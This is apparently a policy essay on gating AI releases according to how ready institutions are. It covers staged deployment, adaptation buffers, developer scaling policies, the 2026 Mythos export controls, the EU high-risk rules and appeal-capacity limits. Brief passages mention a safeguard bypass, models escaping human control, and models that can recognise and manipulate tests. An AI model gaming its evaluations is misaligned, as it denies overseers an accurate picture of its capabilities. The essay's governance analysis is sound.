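Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can still control a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct later.

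The legal study *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that risks are harder to manage when they depend strongly on how people respond to a technology, or when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Both are true of AI. Measuring readiness is one way to follow Collingridge's advice, because it means assessing how fast institutions can correct a mistake without having to predict which mistake it will be.

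Deploying in stages also lets an institution find out whether it is ready before it deploys fully. Take an institution that passed the first test above, with a 0.73 probability of being ready. Full deployment has an expected loss of 0.36B. Suppose it instead uses the system for 5% of its cases, and this trial shows for certain whether it is ready. The trial has an expected loss of only 0.02B. If the institution extends the system to the other 95% only when the trial goes well, the whole plan has an expected gain of 0.67B. The calculation fails if harm appears only after years or only at large scale, since the trial would then go well even at an unready institution.

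Koh and Sanguanmoo make a theoretical case for a similar policy. In their model, a company learns both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass, and it is more willing to take risks than society is. Nobody can scale the technology back once it has grown. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows gets the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", which uses the evidence so far to cap how far the technology can expand in each period. Under somewhat narrower conditions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But they assume that the regulator can observe how far the technology has spread and enforce the cap.

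### Using the time before a capability spreads

For some dangers, any delay will end whatever a government does, so the government can only choose how to use the time. Once one company has built a model with a certain capability, others can soon match it at much lower cost. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

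The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) argues that permanently keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists would require ever more intrusive surveillance and would still fail. Toner thinks governments should use the buffer to prepare, for instance by helping power companies improve their cybersecurity or by stockpiling protective equipment. They can also lengthen it by modestly delaying the release of dangerous capabilities or by forecasting them earlier.

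The buffer may be short. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that the most advanced models were at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If a country's hospitals need a year to fix their most serious weaknesses, a six-month buffer leaves them exposed for the other six months. For each danger, a government could compare the estimated buffer with the time needed for fixes, which would be more useful than a general readiness score.

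Toner doubts that this approach would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new dangers arrived together. Toner is also less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals who get better tools but none with machines more capable than humans.

Bernardi and colleagues describe what a society could do with the time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them, and they divide it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. Against AI-written scam emails, for example, a company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise scams, and put false documents on its servers to mislead anyone who breaks in. Society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. This can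 be very slow, as with measures against smoking, which took decades after people widely understood its harms. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some harms may become permanent before society can respond, so they recommend releasing advanced systems in stages to gain time.

### What each side would have to show

Those who want to wait should be able to say what will be different when the wait is over. That could be the result of a study that doesn't require deployment, or a measured improvement such as faster correction of wrong decisions. They also need evidence that harm from deployment would be hard to undo, and that unready institutions rarely pass their readiness test. Without such evidence, a delay may have serious downsides and leave the government no better informed.

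Those who want to learn by deploying should show that the first harms will be limited, and that someone will notice and correct them before use grows much further. If use doubles every three months and an agency takes a year to find and fix a fault, use will be 16 times as high by the time the fault is fixed. Robodebt took much longer than a year to stop. Supporters of early deployment should also say who will compensate the people harmed, and set the money aside before they start.

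## Who could enforce a readiness gate for AI, and would it last?

A readiness gate works only if someone can delay a release. Developers can hold back their own models, and governments can forbid a release. Both did so in 2026, but neither made the release depend on whether hospitals, courts or regulators were ready.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic made the clearest early promise in September 2023, when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version set out the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of dangerous capability. If the company couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

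Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, after 29 months. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and won't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

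It still commits to delay in some circumstances. These concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All those with such models can argue strongly that they are safe | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
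| Some have such models but weak safeguards | No firm commitment, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last row is probably the most likely. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had crossed the relevant threshold, based on what it expects from future models. These commitments may therefore already matter, though Anthropic itself judges which row applies.

Nothing in Anthropic's policy requires the company to wait for institutions outside the AI industry before a release. The closest provision is a plan to identify the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the policymakers to act.

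The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "high" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI chooses which risks to track partly by asking whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The answer depends partly on society, since a well-prepared country can remedy more. However, OpenAI uses this question to decide what to track, not when to release. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise ties release to a model's capabilities and an internal judgement that its safeguards are adequate.

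A developer can do less if a rival's safeguards are weak, but it doesn't have to wait for a health service to be ready. Gandhi and colleagues designed their country assessments partly so that developers would consider such weaknesses in a country's institutions before a release.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software flaws, is the closest any leading developer has come to a readiness gate. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, these were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a "head start". The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

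Anthropic's condition for wider release concerned the model. The company said it first needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". The programmer Simon Willison quoted this passage and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed less than three months later. This version, Fable 5, was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but with safeguards. If a user asked about certain dangerous topics, an older model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

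Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos too, extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams and life scientists can now apply through verification programmes. Anthropic at first withheld the whole model from nearly everyone, but now withholds only the model's most dangerous abilities from people it hasn't vetted.

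The head start gave institutions time to prepare, but Anthropic didn't make the public release depend on how they used that time. It could have set a readiness gate by waiting, for example, until operators of critical systems had installed patches for 90% of the serious flaws Mythos had found. But that would have let the slowest operators delay the release for everyone else, possibly for years.

### Eighteen days in June

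The US government showed it could stop a leading model within days of its launch. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

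The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. On 30 June the department withdrew the order. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

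The penalty was severe and immediate, which most of the voluntary schemes can't match. But an outsider can't check whether a model is aligned with US interests, and another company couldn't have known in advance what would count as passing. The order also affected people in countries that had no say in it. A German hospital that used Fable 5 lost access whether or not it was ready to use the model safely.

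### Auditors before standards

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should have internal controls on their most advanced models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

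*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to a set of deadlines. Each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee by then. Each company must therefore hire its auditor at least a month before its minimum standards are due, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

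The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that failed its audit would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but it could still release its model. The audits cover companies' controls on their models, so even a thorough audit wouldn't show whether a benefits office could cope with the consequences of a release.

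A separate arrangement, under an executive order of 2 June, gives the government a chance to test models before their public release. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, explains that companies can submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold for inclusion is classified. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework. Secrecy may stop developers from building models just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat every company alike, or whether they moved the threshold after a favoured company crossed it.

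American policy of this kind can also end abruptly. In 2023 President Biden ordered AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). A law would be harder to reverse than an executive order, though Congress could still weaken it or refuse to fund its inspectors.

### Europe delayed the rules instead

The European Union has binding rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the organisations writing the technical standards that companies need for compliance were running late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules until some months after it had confirmed that the standards were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028.

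This was a kind of readiness gate, but it would have delayed the rules while letting the technology go ahead. Companies also help write the standards, so those that disliked the rules could have delayed them further by working slowly. The European Parliament and the member governments both preferred fixed dates, and they settled on December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

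Companies can keep selling these systems in the meantime. Outside the public sector, a system already on the market when the rules start generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so each month of delay lets more systems avoid the rules.

The opposite default would have kept new high-risk systems off the market until the standards existed. That would have protected people better if the systems were dangerous, but it would have punished companies for a delay most of them did not cause. A less drastic option would have been to allow new systems in small trials until the standards were ready.

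### Can anyone measure consensus?

Some proposals would stop the most advanced AI altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the statement uses "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, whereas the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

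The statement doesn't define either condition precisely enough to test. A government could survey experts, but the results would depend on how the question was worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, different groups answered slightly different questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% for a question about advances in AI generally and 10% for one about people being unable to control AI. The second risk is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. A ban that ended once the median fell to 5% would have ended under the first wording but not the second.

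The choice of experts matters too. Employees of the leading developers know the most about the newest models, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable answer. If the rule required 90% agreement and 15% of experts would never agree on any evidence, the ban could never end. Supporters might accept that because they think a mistake would be permanent. Under the decision rule, even a small doubt justifies waiting if the possible loss is enormous compared with the gain.

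Public support is easier to measure, but not much easier to interpret. In a poll the institute published at about the same time, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. People who have never seen such a system may change their minds in either direction, and the poll covered only Americans. A vote in a legislature would be a better test because its members would have to defend a particular text and could reverse it later. Neither condition covers institutions, so scientists could agree that a system was controllable, and voters could welcome it, in a country that still couldn't pay unemployment benefits on time.

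Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The ban depends on an AI system's traits, so better courts or inspectors would not make a forbidden system legal. A pause could become a readiness gate if a law stated which improvements in institutions would end it, and a new department might be able to judge whether institutions had made them.

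### How credible are the existing schemes?

A credible gate needs an independent judge, criteria fixed in advance, a penalty that companies want to avoid, and some hold over competitors. Nothing in force in 2026 has all four:

| Scheme | Who judges | Are the criteria fixed and public? | Penalty | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Mainly Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Public, but Anthropic can revise them | None from outside | Anthropic |
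| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Minimum standards not yet due | None in law | Six American companies |
| June export controls | US Commerce Department | No | Immediate loss of access for foreigners | One company |
| EU high-risk rules | Mostly national authorities | Law is public, but standards are unfinished | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or removal from the market | Companies selling in the EU, from December 2027 |

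The EU's rules come closest to an enforceable readiness gate, though they test products and companies' procedures more than the readiness of the institutions that will use them. Developers outside the EU must also comply if they want European customers, much as foreign airlines depend on American aviation ratings.

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to set criteria in advance for something nobody has seen. The company rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that a steady rate of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if only AI was keeping progress from slowing. There may be good reasons for this exception, but Anthropic wrote it into a rule that Anthropic itself has to follow. An outside body that needed to revise its criteria could at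 least publish the old and new versions and judge current models by both.

Anthropic has strict rules for choosing outside reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But Anthropic has to complete an outside review only when its report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

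Developers and governments could both manipulate a readiness gate. Developers might design models to do well on the tests, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to recognise and manipulate tests. Governments could inflate their institutions' scores, as some did to join the euro. A gate that tested both would need unfamiliar tests for the models and surprise drills for the institutions.

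### What one developer's restraint can buy

Even if one developer keeps its promises, others will eventually release a similar model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

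Suppose a developer has a dangerous capability ready and withholds it, and a downloadable model with the same capability appears three months later. The extra time for everyone else is then:

extra time = the shorter of (how long the developer waits) and (three months)

| How long the developer waits | Extra time if it acts alone | Extra time if all developers wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
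| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 12 months |

If one developer delays a model by a year but a competitor releases a similar one after three months, the first developer loses a year of sales and hospitals and banks get only three more months to prepare. This is the strongest argument for Anthropic's decision to make its promises depend on what competitors do. It also supports binding all developers by law, as Anthropic recommends.

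The three-month figure is rough. It comes from general benchmarks, and the gap in cybersecurity seemed to be about twice as long in October. A rival with a closed model might match the capability much sooner. But makers of downloadable models may learn from the outputs of released models, so withholding a model could also slow them down.

An American law would have a similar limit unless China had one too, because Kimi would still arrive about three months later. The White House accord covers even less, since Amazon hasn't signed it. Any gate that relies on withdrawing approval also works poorly for downloadable models, because once people have copied a model, its developer can't take it back or stop them from removing its safeguards.

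Three months can still be valuable. A bank that installs patches within days could fix many of its worst weaknesses in that time, especially if the developer tells it where to look. A hospital that needs a year would need help with the repairs, because restraint by one company wouldn't give it enough time.

### Who gains from a refusal?

Some people benefit when an institution fails a readiness test, even if it should have passed. Companies that supply the existing systems keep their customers, and staff whose work the AI would do keep their jobs. An agency that fails may get a larger budget. Officials also have reason to be cautious. They may face an inquiry if they approve a system that hurts people, but those who would have benefited from a rejected system rarely find out. Developers, and ministers who have promised quick results, have equally strong reasons to want institutions to pass.

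The risk of permanent refusal is greatest when the body that has to prepare doesn't want the technology. Suffolk County blocked a nuclear plant for years by declining to plan for an accident. A law could reduce this risk by requiring every refusal to list the faults that must be corrected and to expire after, say, a year unless the judge tests again. If the judge misses that deadline, the law could allow a small trial. Allowing full deployment instead would give developers a reason to obstruct the test and wait for the deadline to pass.

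A gate that required every country to be ready would almost certainly stay shut. Suppose each of 195 countries has a 95% chance of being ready by a certain date, independently of the others. The chance that all are ready is 0.95 to the power of 195, or about 1 in 22,000. Even if each country had a 99% chance, the chance that all are ready would be only 14%.

Many uses of AI don't need to wait until every country is ready. Bolivia's courts would be no safer if Denmark held off using AI to assess benefit claims. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases are different because they cross borders. Giving every country a veto would block nearly every release, but ignoring other countries would leave the least prepared exposed to the harm. A compromise would be to require developers or richer governments to help the most vulnerable countries before a release. Project Glasswing did a little of this by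 giving organisations in other countries early access.

### Gates by sector, user and scale

A gate for one sector avoids some of these problems because it can rely on a regulator that already knows the work and can punish violations, such as the authority that approves medical devices. But such a gate is easy to evade if a general chatbot can do the same job as the restricted system. For example, a doctor whose hospital has rejected a diagnostic system can paste the symptoms into a chatbot.

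Gates that restrict access by user, such as the Mythos verification programmes, can give defenders a capability before attackers get it. They tend to favour large organisations, which have security teams that can apply for access and use the model. A small hospital may need the help more but have no staff to apply for it.

A readiness gate for a public agency can have more outcomes than yes or no. Legara and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that stop a system, weaknesses that limit it to a pilot, and weaknesses that only need monitoring while it goes ahead.

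A gate by scale could be more exact. An agency could tie the number of automated decisions to the number of appeals its staff can hear:

most decisions per week = appeals staff can hear per week / share of decisions that people appeal

If reviewers can handle 25 appeals a week and 2% of decisions are appealed, the limit is 1,250 decisions a week. A sensible agency would stay below that, perhaps at 1,000, to leave headroom. If it trained twice as many reviewers, it could double the limit without anyone having to declare it "ready". The developer would earn money in the meantime, and both it and the agency would have reason to want more reviewers.

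The agency could cheat by making appeals harder, which would lower the appeal rate and raise the limit. A safer measure would be the share of wrong decisions that independent staff find in a random sample. If 8% are wrong and reviewers can correct 25 a week, the limit falls to about 310. This kind of gate works only for systems whose use someone can count and restrict, which excludes models that people run on their own computers.

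### Triggers that act on institutions

A government could also make help for institutions automatic, without restricting AI. The United States already does this in a small way with unemployment insurance. People in a state can get up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming them averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its level in the same period of the previous two years. Officials don't have to agree on what caused the job losses, which would be useful if economists still disagreed about whether AI was responsible.

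After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer 20% above its recent level. Some states would have lost the extra weeks of benefits while many people were still out of work, so Congress let them compare with an earlier year. A trigger for AI should therefore include a fixed level as well as a comparison with the recent past.

Similar triggers could release money for temporary staff when an agency has run at 90% of its capacity for a month, or send engineers to small hospitals when reports of computer break-ins double. The June executive order set up part of what the second trigger would need. CGTN reports that it directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and ways to fix them. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse doesn't automatically get more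 staff when attacks rise.

These triggers can rest on much weaker evidence than a gate, because a false alarm wastes some money but doesn't keep a useful technology from anyone. If extra staff cost $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm in a surge, hiring them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a surge is above 10%. Developers have little reason to fight such a rule unless they have to pay for it, and people who rely on the agency have a reason to defend it.

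The help still has to arrive in time. Arizona needed five weeks to train claims staff even in an emergency, so a trigger based on late payments would act only after people had gone without money, while one based on new claims would act sooner. Extra staff can't undo permanent harm, such as deaths from an engineered disease, so triggers are no substitute for the power to hold back a model that could cause it.
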